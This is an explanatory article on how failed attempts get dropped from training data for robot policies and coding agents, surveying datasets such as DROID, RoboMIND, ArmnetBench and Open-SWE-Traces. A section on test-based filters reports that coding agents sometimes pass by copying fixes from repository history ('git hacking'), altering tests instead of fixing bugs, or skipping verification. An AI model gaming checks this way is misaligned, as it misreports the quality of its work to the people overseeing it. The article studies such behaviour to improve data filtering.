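The filter also changes which situations appear in the data. Each situation's share of the kept attempts equals its original share times its success rate, divided by the overall success rate. Suppose the robot tries to pick up 1,000 mugs and succeeds with 90% of the 900 that are upright and 10% of the 100 that are lying on their side. The filter keeps 810 attempts with upright mugs and 10 with fallen ones. Fallen mugs, where the robot most needs to improve, drop from 10% of the original attempts to 1.2% of the training data.

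If the robot never succeeds with a fallen mug, the situation disappears from the data. The formula for the kept share of each action is then undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Brun and Sun remove such situations from the problem and note that this rules out any improvement there. A deployed robot will still come across fallen mugs. Its neural network may apply something useful it learned from upright mugs, which this theory does not model, but the training data contain no example of handling a fallen one.

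### How small errors compound

Even without a filter, demonstrations lack the situations that skilled operators avoid, such as the mug left hanging askew by an off-centre grasp.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how costly this can be. Suppose that, in the situations an expert encounters, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability e at each step. The task lasts T steps, and each step can cost at most 1. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

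policy's cost ≤ expert's cost + eT²

The square comes from two factors of T. The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about e. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, so it may keep making mistakes for up to T more steps. Multiplying the two gives eT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as an inability to get back on track, and adds that the extra loss can never exceed T, the loss from getting every step wrong.

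For example, with an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 200 steps, a policy that recovered immediately from every mistake would make 0.2 mistakes per attempt on average. If it never recovered, it would spend about 19 steps per attempt in error, almost a hundred times as many. The bound is 40 steps. Doubling the length of the task doubles the number of mistakes in the first case but roughly quadruples it in the second.

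Ross and colleagues note that the cost does grow with the square of T in some problems. They also show that it grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover quickly from the policy's mistakes and the policy has learned to act well in the situations it reaches by itself. Their method, DAgger, trains the policy to do this by asking the expert what to do in those situations.

A successful attempt that includes a recovery shows both a mistake, such as a mug hanging askew, and the action that corrects it. Adding failed attempts to the demonstrations is a poor substitute, because they may well show the mistake but not the correction.

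The later paper *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the extra cost need not grow with the square of T. It analyses behaviour cloning with the log-probability loss described earlier, for an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. If the policy uses one network for all steps, and that network can represent the expert, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If the total cost is also capped, for example because only task success counts, the extra cost need not grow with T at all. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the policy's shortfall.

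However, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, such as the forces and positions of a robot arm. This can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of a small disturbance fades by itself. In the paper's simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning eventually produced larger errors than random commands.

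The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. The proof by Foster and colleagues requires the policy to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time, which is possible when choosing between words or menu items. A robot's movements, however, always differ slightly from the expert's. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing compounding error as more benign when states and actions are discrete. The theory therefore gives robot teams more reason to worry than software teams. But it describes worst cases, and the simulated walker did not show the problem even though its actions are continuous.

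Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid exponential growth. One is to use more complex policies, including those that plan several movements at a time, as many current robot policies do. Another is to collect expert data that are sufficiently "spread" to cover an area around the usual path instead of a thin line along it. This suggests that near-identical, flawless demonstrations may be worse for training than ones in which operators start from awkward positions or wobble and correct themselves. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists compounding errors among the difficulties that learned robot policies still face after deployment.

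### Estimating risk when failures go unrecorded

Missing failures also distort estimates of how dangerous an agent is. Suppose that an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero, since a rare failure could simply not have come up. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

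(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 0.03%.

This calculation assumes that somebody would have recorded any failure that occurred. If each failure has only a probability r of entering the record, the chance that a trial produces a recorded failure is rp. Putting rp in place of p gives

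(1 − rp)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/(rn)

For 10,000 trials with no recorded failures, the bound depends heavily on r:

| Share of failures recorded (r) | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |

If only 1% of failures are recorded, an agent with no recorded failures could still have failed 300 times. On average, three of those failures would be recorded, but there is a 5% chance that none would be. An evaluator who ignored the unrecorded failures would put the upper bound on failures a hundred times too low.

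The same correction applies when the record contains failures. Five recorded failures in 10,000 trials look like a rate of 0.05%, but if only 1% of failures are recorded (r = 1%), the best estimate is 5%. In an archive that keeps only successes, r is zero, so the absence of failures is no evidence of safety, however large the archive.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and similar to the agent's real work. Ten thousand runs of the same twenty tasks give much less information about new tasks than the formula implies. The value of r probably differs between kinds of failure, too. People probably notice a smashed mug more often than a skipped check, so using a single value of r will tend to make less noticeable failures look rarer than they are.

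Estimating r is the hardest part, because the record does not contain the missed failures. A later discovery can set a rough upper limit on r. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity test runs found three real incidents and missed at least one, so it caught at most three-quarters of the known cases. An evaluator can also plant known failures in the transcripts and count how many the reviewers catch, but this will overestimate r if the planted failures are easier to spot than real ones.

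## What robot demonstration datasets keep and leave out

The share of failed attempts in a public robot dataset depends much more on how people recorded, checked and filtered the data than on how often the robot or its operator failed. Developers train many policies on the same few large datasets, so one team's decision to drop failures can affect many later robots.

### One attempt, from recording to training

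Suppose an operator uses a robot arm to put a plate into a rack, but the plate misses its slot and slips out. The record of this failure can be lost at several points before a policy is trained on the data.

Operators who choose their own tasks may drift towards easy ones, so harder tasks might not be attempted at all. In the DROID project, operators first listed all the tasks a scene allowed, and software then picked one at random for each episode. Khazatsky and colleagues explain that this kept the collection from leaning towards easier tasks.

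If a plate slips during a demonstration, the operator might delete the episode and start again, or pick the plate up and continue. Some projects restrict such recoveries. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 34,500 demonstrations by two-armed robots, totaling 720 hours and collected over two months. The project strictly limited how often an operator could retry after a failure and how long the robot could stand still.

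If the episode is saved, the operator marks it as a success or a failure, and may mark a failure as a success by mistake. Inspectors may then reject the episode for poor quality, and the team may publish failed episodes separately or not at all.

Some episodes go missing at release for reasons unrelated to whether the robot failed. According to a notice in DROID's *Exploring the Dataset*, the team missed 20% of the episodes when it blurred faces and copied the raw recordings for release. The team was uploading the missing episodes when it wrote the notice, and the version prepared for training was complete. Such an accident probably leaves the share of failures roughly unchanged, because it should remove successes and failures at similar rates.

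Finally, whoever downloads the dataset may filter it again.

### DROID after its release

About 17% of the released DROID episodes are failures. Fang and colleagues used DROID to train MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model whose code and training data are public. They kept 74,604 episodes, all marked successful. Their filter removed every failure but only about 2% of the successes.

The filter also required a written instruction, taken from the fuller descriptions that the DROID team had added for successful episodes. This requirement alone would probably have removed nearly all the failures. So a team can lose failures from its data just because earlier annotators didn't describe them.

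Another rule kept only stretches of at least one second in which the robot moved without pausing. This removes idle time, but it may cut the moment when an operator stops, sees that a grasp has gone wrong and decides what to do.

MolmoAct2 also used recordings that hobbyists and researchers had made with the SO-100 and SO-101, two low-cost robot arms. After filtering, 38,059 episodes from 1,222 datasets remained. One filter removed "eval-style" datasets, which presumably means recordings of policies under test, where failures are common. Another used a reward model to score three episodes from each dataset and dropped the whole dataset if the average score was too low.

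There is a reasonable case for this filtering. Fang and colleagues list failed attempts among DROID's weaknesses as training data, along with idle stretches and repetitive instructions. Their model, MolmoAct2, outperformed strong competitors, including π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model, on the seven benchmarks they used. But MolmoAct2 also had a new architecture and other new data, so its results don't show how much the filtering helped.

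### RoboMIND's quality checks

*RoboMIND* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) contains about 107,000 successful trajectories from four types of robot, roughly 30,000 of them from simulation. It also includes about 5,000 failures from real robots, each with a description of its cause. In one, a plate slips out of a rack because the arm missed the slot. In another, the gripper opens and drops a carrot, presumably because the operator triggered it by accident. Failures make up about 4% of the release and 6% of its real-robot trajectories.

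Inspectors first skimmed each video for technical faults, then examined it frame by frame or in slow motion. They looked for eight problems:

- unnecessary contact with an object
- jerky or interrupted movement
- repeated attempts to grasp after a failure
- abnormal shaking of the arm
- a collision with nearby objects before the grasp
- distorted images
- incorrect placement of an object
- a gripper that leaves the camera's view

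Of the inspection rules, only the one on incorrect placement necessarily means the robot missed its goal. An episode could also fail inspection because the gripper slipped once, even if it took hold on the second try and the robot finished the job. The rule against repeated grasping therefore removes recoveries, and the rules on contact and collisions probably remove near misses. Wu and colleagues describe their released failures mainly as tasks that an operator or robot did not complete, so a successful attempt with one slip may be missing from both the 107,000 successes and the 5,000 failures.

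These rules make sense for imitation learning, but the team could have released the slips and recoveries under a separate label, as it did with the failures.

### Open X-Embodiment and other pooled data

Open X-Embodiment combines existing datasets from many laboratories into about 1.4 million trajectories. The share of failed attempts is hard to establish because each laboratory made its own choices about what to include before contributing. Contributors can use the enrolment form only for datasets that their owners have already published under a permissive licence. The form has fields for metadata so that users can select, for example, all trajectories from one type of arm or all those with a wrist camera. Neither example concerns whether the attempt succeeded.

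A comparison by Wu and colleagues lists Open X-Embodiment as having no failure data. It lists DROID the same way, although the DROID paper reports 16,000 failures, so the comparison is weak evidence that Open X-Embodiment has none. Other researchers may easily overlook failures that a team leaves out of its headline count.

Ye and colleagues released a still more uniform pool in November 2026, with 972,324 episodes and 10,208 hours from six families of datasets, some of them simulated. They marked 135 hours (1.3%) for exclusion after checking for sudden jumps in the recorded motion, extreme values, and mismatches between the robot's joint angles, its position and its commands. A recording of a robot smoothly placing a plate beside the rack instead of in it would pass all these checks, so the exclusions identify faulty recordings but can't be used to estimate how many attempts failed.

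| Dataset | Failed attempts | Outcome label | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Depends on the contributing laboratory | No common label among the form's examples | Unknown |
| DROID | Released but not counted | Success or failure | 17% |
| MolmoAct2's version of DROID | Removed | All successful | 0% |
| RoboMIND | Released separately | Success, or failure with a cause | 4% |
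| MolmoAct2's two-armed data | Limited number of retries | Presented as demonstrations | Unknown |
| Ye and colleagues' pool | Depends on the source dataset | Marks for faulty recordings | Unknown |

### ArmnetBench, a release made mostly of failures

Testing a policy on a real robot already produces failures, which researchers usually score on the spot. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released every scored attempt from one such test, ArmnetBench, except two with incorrect resets and any corrupted or unlabelled recordings. The tasks included stacking blocks, folding a tea towel and putting a candle into a lantern.

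Operators recorded 50 demonstrations by teleoperation for each of 12 tasks. The team trained or fine-tuned seven policies on them, including five vision-language-action models (VLAs), and ran each policy on the same robot set-up. One operator supervised all three set-ups, rearranged the objects by hand before each rollout and judged the result. A rollout was "suboptimal" if the robot reached the goal but finished poorly.

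| | Successful | Suboptimal | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Policy rollouts | 724 | 106 | 2,288 | 3,118 |
| All episodes | 1,324 | 106 | 2,288 | 3,718 |

Failures make up 73.4% of the rollouts and none of the demonstrations. The demonstrations are "successful by construction" because the team collected 50 successes per task, however many attempts that took. They therefore don't show how hard the tasks were for the policies. For example, all 50 demonstrations of pushing a cable into a holder succeeded, but all 270 rollouts of that task failed.

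The failure rate applies to these policies after training on only 50 demonstrations per task. In the main benchmark, *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) reports clean success rates from 15% for the weakest policy to 48% for π0.5. MolmoAct2's rate was 19%, although it had outperformed π0.5 in its developers' tests. According to the paper, such rates depend on how the team trained each policy and connected it to the robot. The paper's total of 3,118 episodes consists of 2,518 benchmark rollouts and the 600 demonstrations. The 3,118 rollouts in the table are the same 2,518 plus 600 from extra sessions, which were added in the later release.

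### How episode length gives away the label

In this release, the team cut successful and suboptimal rollouts at the moment the robot finished, but failed rollouts ran until the operator stopped them. Failures therefore tend to end with idle motion that successes lack. Selvaraj and colleagues warn that both this idle motion and the episode's length "leak the label", so a model trained to recognise failures could rely on these cues instead of the failure itself.

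Suppose most successful recordings last 15 seconds and most failures last 40. A model could classify nearly all of them correctly by labeling any recording over 30 seconds a failure, without using any information about the object. Its high score on the original data would not reveal this flaw. On a new robot, it would label a slow success as a failure and a five-second recording in which the object fell off the table as a success.

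Selvaraj and colleagues recommend training on recordings of matched length or on clipped ones, though clipping too early could remove the failure itself. Reinforcement learning from stored data raises a related problem. The last frame of every episode carries a marker that normally means the task has ended, but after a failure it only records when the operator gave up. The robot might still have succeeded with more time.

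The pictures contain another unintended clue to the outcome. One camera was misaligned and another slightly blurred for every policy except MolmoAct2. A model could learn to tell which policy was running and guess the outcome from that policy's usual success rate. The labels also reflect one person's judgement. Some objects wore out during the tests, so later attempts may have been harder.

These problems are fixable, and other datasets may have similar ones that nobody has documented. A team that wants to publish useful failures should let all recordings run for the same length of time after the task ends, or at least store when each attempt succeeded or clearly failed.

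### Test results that never become datasets

*ArmnetBench v0.1* compares its benchmark with eight other real-world benchmarks: REPLAB, SceneReplica, FurnitureBench, FMB, AutoEval, RoboArena, RoboDojo and VLA-REPLICA. According to the comparison, none released its policy rollouts as a collection with an outcome label on each. Seven of the eight score attempts as successes or failures, so their labels must have existed at some point.

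The makers of a competing benchmark compiled this comparison, which covers only eight projects, and they describe its entries as "qualitative characterisations". Still, it suggests that laboratories label many real-robot failures but never share them.

RoboColosseum, a project with Hugging Face, plans to offer 10,000 hours of tests on more than 100 robots and publish every rollout, including the failures, according to *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026).

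### Datasets built around failures

Researchers have deliberately collected data on robot failures since at least the 1990s. *Robot Execution Failures* (Lopes and Camarinha-Matos, 1998) provides 463 examples of force and torque readings, covering problems such as a failed approach to a grasp. Each example has 15 readings over 315 milliseconds, starting just after the robot's software detected a failure. Together, the examples last less than two and a half minutes. They can help a program classify a failure from the forces on the arm, but they contain no images or robot commands and don't show what led up to the failure.

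More than twenty years later, *FINO-Net* (2020) still criticized large robot datasets for ignoring failures, and introduced a dataset with video, depth and sound. It named RoboTurk as one of the datasets that ignored failures, although Wu and colleagues list RoboTurk as containing failure data. Both may be right if RoboTurk contains failures that nobody organised for study.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret created the BotFails dataset because datasets about failure were scarce (*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, 2026). It covers ten tasks, including pouring coffee and soldering. Its labels separate real failures, such as a spilled cup, from harmless oddities, such as a person walking past in the background. The data vendor Claru's catalogue entry, *kantine botfails*, lists 144 anomalous episodes plus normal demonstrations.

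The failure detector for BotFails was built from successful demonstrations alone. Its first stage flags scenes that depart from the demonstrations, and a model that relates images to text then judges whether the departure matters. So a team may not need recorded failures to build a detector, though it does need them to measure how well the detector works. On BotFails, the first stage scored 70.5 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

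*Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) introduces ViFailback, a dataset with a far larger collection of failures. It has 5,202 real-robot trajectories from 100 tasks. Of these, 4,545 are failures, and human operators produced at least 4,338 of them by teleoperation. Recording failures this way is therefore practical when a team sets out to do it.

Failure data also comes from simulation. *RoboFAC* (2025) has 8,960 simulated failures but only 480 real ones. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 3,303 simulated trajectories, of which 2,260 failed. Most of the systems tested were language models that controlled a simulated arm through software tools, and the release includes the models' recorded reasoning.

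Each of LEAF's 40 tasks is designed with a hidden trap that makes the usual approach fail. In one, a card lies flat on a board and is too thin to pinch from above, so the agent has to slide it to the edge and grip the part that sticks out. Because of these traps, the 68% failure share is not an estimate of how often robots fail at ordinary work.

Many of LEAF's successes contain mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the two best performers, succeeded on its first attempt in half of the test cases. It made and repaired an error in 87% of those successes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 68% of its first-attempt successes. Many of these trajectories would probably fail inspection under rules like RoboMIND's.

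Xie and colleagues nevertheless used only successful trajectories when they fine-tuned four robot policies on LEAF data. The best policy succeeded on its first attempt in 16% of held-out cases. This low success rate doesn't establish that including failures would have helped, since the training data also covered only two versions of each task.

Oopsie Data is a multi-university project that crowdsources records of robot failures. The RobIn Lab at the University of Texas at Austin has announced that the project is open for contributions, but the announcement does not give the dataset's size. Selvaraj and colleagues have submitted the ArmnetBench episodes to the project.

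| Dataset | Setting | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Real | about 16,000 | about 76,000 |
| RoboMIND | Real and simulated | about 5,000 | about 107,000 |
| ViFailback | Real | 4,545 | 657 |
| ArmnetBench | Real | 2,288 | 1,324, plus 106 suboptimal |
| LEAF | Simulated | 2,260 | 1,043 |
| *RoboFAC* | Real | 480 | 122 |
| *RoboFAC* | Simulated | 8,960 | 1,160 |
| BotFails | Real | 144 anomalous episodes | Not listed |

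DROID has about twice as many real-robot failures as ViFailback, ArmnetBench, BotFails and the real part of RoboFAC combined, even though its team did not set out to collect them. Adding task descriptions to DROID's failures might take less work than recording new ones to expand the supply of failure data.

The gap is also wide when measured in hours. ArmnetBench contains about 26 hours and LEAF about 90 simulated hours, compared with 350 for DROID's successes and more than 10,000 for Ye and colleagues' pool. Newer failure collections range in size from *FailPoint-X* (2026), with 629 failures, to *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), which has 124,354 trajectories and is larger than RoboMIND.

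### Why teams drop failures

The best-documented reason for leaving out failures is concern about what a model trained by imitation will learn from them. Wu and colleagues write that they filtered out failures to maintain the quality of the dataset, and Fang and colleagues write that they limited retries to keep quality consistent. *Forge failure v1*, a small public dataset of 51 failed episodes, keeps them apart from the matching successes because "imitation learning on failed trajectories teaches failing". According to its description, a failure detector cannot be trained without failed episodes.

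Five other reasons are plausible. Sources document the underlying costs or problems, but the step from there to dropping failures is mostly inference:

| Reason | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Operator time | Recording needs people, hardware and repeated resets | Teams spend their limited time on successes |
| Storage | DROID takes up 1.7 terabytes in its training format and 8.7 in its raw form | Teams delete failures to save space |
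| Unclear labels | Public datasets contain placeholder descriptions, and oddities can be harmless | Teams discard attempts that they can't classify easily |
| Wear on hardware | Objects wore out during the ArmnetBench tests | Operators avoid failures or stop attempts early |
| Commercial secrecy | Developers of leading VLAs keep their training data private | Companies hold failures that outsiders never see |

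Operator time is probably a bigger obstacle to explaining failures than to saving recordings of them. ArmnetBench estimates, in retrospect, that resetting and scoring a rollout took about ten seconds of active work, or under nine hours for all 3,118. Writing down what went wrong, and when, would take much longer. RoboMIND's inspectors did this kind of work, but they were already checking the videos frame by frame for other reasons.

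Storage looks like a weak reason for a project of DROID's size to discard failures. If DROID's failures are about as long as its successes, they take up 0.3 to 0.4 terabytes in the training format, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Storage costs may matter more to a small laboratory that keeps uncompressed video from several cameras.

Damage is a more serious concern, though it mainly affects which failures happen in the first place. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to study the damage a household robot can do to itself or its surroundings. An operator who sees the arm heading for a glass will presumably stop it, so the recording, if anyone saves it, shows an interrupted attempt rather than a collision.

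Fang and colleagues describe the training data of most leading VLAs as proprietary, which limits what anyone can conclude about the field as a whole. Companies with many robots at work may have recorded far more failures than any public dataset contains, and may already train on them.

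## How failed runs are filtered out of training data for software agents

Most failed runs by software agents never reach the fine-tuning data, because rejection sampling is designed to remove them. Yet software teams have fewer reasons than robotics teams to lose records of failure. A failed run doesn't break objects or take up an operator's time, and a program can usually test the result, so labeling the run takes little effort.

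### From task to training set

*Marathoner*, from September 2026, describes how to train a small language model to work on programming tasks for hours at a time. The researchers prepared the fine-tuning data in five steps:

1. They collected 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) that each added a feature to a public GitHub repository. They restored each repository to its state just before the change, so that an agent could try to add the same feature.
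2. They took the tests for each task from the repository. Some came with the pull request and check the new feature, while older ones check that nothing else has broken.
3. They picked 50,000 tasks and made 3,000 harder ones, each by joining five other tasks together.
4. A large model, Kimi K3, attempted all 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses, with time limits of 5 to 40 hours.
5. A run scored 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The small model trained only on the runs that scored 1.

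| Harness | Successful runs | Share of the 53,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,159 | 26.7% |
| Codex | 13,583 | 25.6% |
| OpenClaw | 13,078 | 24.7% |

The last column assumes one attempt per task in each harness. The researchers do not state how many attempts they made, so about a quarter is an upper bound on the survival rate.

The training data cover somewhere between about 14,000 tasks, if Kimi K3 solved the same ones in every harness, and almost 41,000, if it never solved a task in more than one. So between 23% and 73% of the tasks have no example in the data. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since a model tends to find the same tasks hard in any harness.

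Training on the runs that passed the filter raised the small model's success rate from 43.8% to 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 27.3% to 49.7% on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The filter also removes faulty tasks, because it keeps only tasks that at least one run has solved. A task that every run fails may have a broken test or an instruction that omits something the tests require.

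### What the filter removes

A run can fail because of one late mistake after hours of good work. The joined tasks in *Marathoner* make this especially likely, since a run that completes four of the five parts still scores 0.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely failed runs resemble successful ones. For each of 47 programming tasks, the researchers merged several successful runs into a map of working routes, then scored other runs on how well they matched the map and how orderly they were. Of 679 failed runs, 54.9% stayed fairly close to a working route. The researchers conclude that roughly half of the failures were recoverable, but they infer this from the scores, not from repairing the runs.

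In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked the model that produced each failed run to estimate the run's chance of success at successive steps. In 98.9% of the annotated runs, the estimate rose while the agent explored the code and fell as the agent approached its final submission. The model made these estimates when the run's failure was already known, so hindsight may have influenced them. Peng and colleagues train on the parts of each run where the estimate rose, which an ordinary filter would discard with the rest of the run.

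The filter also removes whole tasks when no attempt succeeds. In *FailForge*, a strong model made five attempts at each of 2,401 programming tasks and never solved 832 of them (35%). Five more attempts at each of those solved only 119, so 30% of all the tasks still had no successful run to train on. Mathematics training has the same problem. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, found that a model nearly always failed about 18% of the problems in one large collection.

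Hard tasks are under-represented among those that remain. With five attempts per task, a task with a 10% success rate has a 59% chance of failing every time and supplying no example. In *SWE-Master* (2026), researchers ran each task 3 to 12 times. Most successful runs took between 20 and 60 turns, which suggests that most of the solved tasks were relatively simple.

Some teams reduce this tilt toward easy tasks by dropping those that the model solves most often. *daVinci-Env* (2026) ran each task four times and kept successful runs only from tasks that the model had solved once or twice. *BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains an agent to answer questions by browsing the web, sampled four answers per question, kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, and chose the correct run with the most steps for each. Both rules still leave out tasks that the model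 never solves.

In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when failures stay in the training data. They fine-tuned a model on all 207,489 coding runs in their collection and, separately, on only the runs that solved the task. Without extended reasoning, the model trained on all runs solved 57.1% of SWE-bench Multilingual, a test in several programming languages, compared with 49.6% for the model trained only on successes. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 59.8% and 57.7%.

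The full collection is about three times as large as the set of successful runs, so the extra data may explain the gain. The researchers had also removed many of the worst runs, including any that reached the step limit or produced no code change, so the result at most supports keeping the failures that remained.

### What the filter lets through

A filter based on tests keeps any run whose final code passes, however the agent produced it. Sahoo and colleagues classed 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as "lucky passes", in which the agent passed despite a weak process. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, both now old models.

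| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests did not catch | 41 |
| Short run with no verification | 19 |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Not all of these runs make bad training data. Fifteen took a valid route that other runs rarely used, and a trial-and-error run may contain useful recoveries. The 41 partial fixes are more worrying because they are false successes. However, an automatic rule assigned the categories and may have misclassified some runs.

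The 19 unverified runs show that a filter can also reward agents for skipping checks. Such a filter would also keep the near misses in the IBM study, where an airline agent reached the correct final state without making a required look-up.

An agent can also pass the tests by cheating. Many coding tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed, and the fix may still be in the repository's stored history, where an agent can find and copy it. Ahmad and colleagues call this "git hacking", after Git, the program that stores the history. They scanned every shell command and discarded runs that used certain history commands. They also removed runs that changed the tests instead of fixing the bug. *daVinci-Env* discarded any run containing "git pull", which downloads newer code.

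Kimi K3 had internet access during the *Marathoner* runs, and its tasks came from public pull requests. The researchers describe filtering runs only by test result. An agent could therefore have passed by copying the finished feature from the internet, though there is no evidence that any did.

A stricter filter can remove some of these runs. *SWE-Prime* (2026) starts from 32,161 successful runs and trains only on selected segments. *daVinci-Env* uses a related technique that leaves out of the loss any step that triggered an error. The mistake stays in the context, so the model can learn the correction without learning to make the mistake.

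### Whether reinforcement learning fills the gap

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns from failed runs. In *Marathoner*, reinforcement learning raised the small model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 58.4% to 77.5%. A developer might reasonably ask why it matters that fine-tuning discarded failed runs.

The answer depends partly on how the group-based methods described earlier score each run. They usually divide the difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation:

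advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the earlier example, where two of eight runs succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. In the basic method, every action in a run gets the same advantage, so training also discourages the sound steps in a failed run.

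A group in which all eight runs fail still teaches the model nothing, because every advantage is zero. Such groups are common on hard tasks, assuming that the runs are independent:

| Success rate on the task | Chance that all eight runs fail |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

Dropping these groups, as the DAPO method does, saves computation during the update, but only after the runs have been generated. Peng and colleagues instead keep generating runs, up to a fixed limit, until they can form a group with a suitable mix of successes and failures. This helps with tasks the model occasionally solves, but if the model never succeeds within the limit, the advantages are still zero.

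In *Marathoner*, a failed run can earn partial credit. A language model summarises each run and awards a bonus of 0.5 if the second half contains an especially valuable step, whether or not the run passes. If all eight runs fail but two earn the bonus, the usual scaling gives those two an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had passed. The failed runs then provide a learning signal, but it depends entirely on the language model's assessment. When the researchers raised the bonus to 0.8, performance fell, which they attribute to too little weight on correctness in some runs.

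Even when a failed run contributes to training, all that remains of it is a small change in the model's weights unless someone saves the transcript. Nobody can search the weights to count how often the agent altered a test, and another team cannot use them to train a failure detector. One pass over *Marathoner*'s 8,000 reinforcement-learning tasks produces 64,000 runs whose transcripts could be lost this way.

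Saved runs can be useful later. Peng and colleagues used runs from past reinforcement-learning experiments to train a small model that chooses between candidate solutions, which raised their agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 69.7% to 73.0%. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes a coding agent trained only with reinforcement learning, announced the release of its training and evaluation logs along with its data and code.

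### Public collections of agent runs

Failed software runs are much easier to find in public than failed robot attempts. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* contains about 103,000 failed coding runs, and the failures released by Ahmad and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues bring the total to about 278,000. DROID contains 16,000 failed robot trajectories.

| Collection | Type of task | Runs | Failed runs | Labels |
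|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-SWE-Traces | Coding | 207,489 | 142,245 | Pass or fail |
| CoderForge-Preview | Coding | about 258,000 | about 103,000 | Pass or fail |
| Orchard's coding data | Coding | 107,185 | 32,536 | Pass or fail |
| AgentLens-Bench | Coding | 1,815 | 679 | Pass or fail, quality score and wasted steps |

These counts do not measure how often agents fail. One of the four parts of Orchard's coding data has 12,213 successes and no failures because of how the team assembled it. In the Open-SWE-Traces paper, the counts imply that 31% of runs solved their task, but the stated pass rate is about 40.6%.

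A pass-or-fail label is enough for some purposes. *SWE-Critix* (2026) used CoderForge-Preview to train models that judge whether a coding run succeeded. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examines how well the early part of a run predicts failure, using 147,002 labelled runs from Open-SWE-Traces and a collection by the cloud company Nebius. But the label does not show where a run went wrong or whether a successful agent broke a rule.

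*OpenClawBench* (2026) labels 26,503 tool-use runs in more detail. The labels record whether something went wrong in the process, the type of problem and the earliest harmful step. Only 440 runs in the release have human labels, and the main collection leaves out runs that the labelling process could not classify with high confidence. Ambiguous cases, which may include many near misses, are therefore probably scarce.

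Public data on web and desktop agents also includes failures. *TraceGraph* (2026) analyses a release of 7,329 runs by five models, including 3,270 web searches and 984 runs in which an agent had to follow a company's policies. Most of the runs are labelled as successes or failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses 5,000 desktop trajectories from the AgentNet dataset, of which 36.4% completed the task. *CoEvoke* (2026) provides 4,567 runs by teams of agents, whether or not they succeeded.

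Other releases include only successful runs. *Polar* (2026) describes a public set of coding runs that all passed the tests. The researchers kept the filter simple so that others could reproduce their work, and note that a team could keep the rejected runs to train a verifier.

Most of these runs come from benchmarks or tasks built for training. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 635,886 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public GitHub projects. Because these logs are public on GitHub, the collection could include sessions regardless of outcome. An earlier collection, SWE-chat, covers only developers who installed a logging tool and chose to save its records, which *AgentLogs* argues biases it towards successes.

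AgentLogs has no direct label for whether the agent did what the developer wanted. It links sessions to their pull requests, so a researcher can see whether the developer accepted the change. Acceptance is an imperfect substitute, since developers can accept faulty code or reject good code for unrelated reasons. Nearly all the sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot.

Combining collections of runs takes work. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) needed 45 separate programs to read 64,380 public evaluation runs from 43 agent frameworks, because the frameworks had no common format. The runs are attempts at SWE-bench Verified, so a developer who trained on them could no longer use that benchmark as a fair test.

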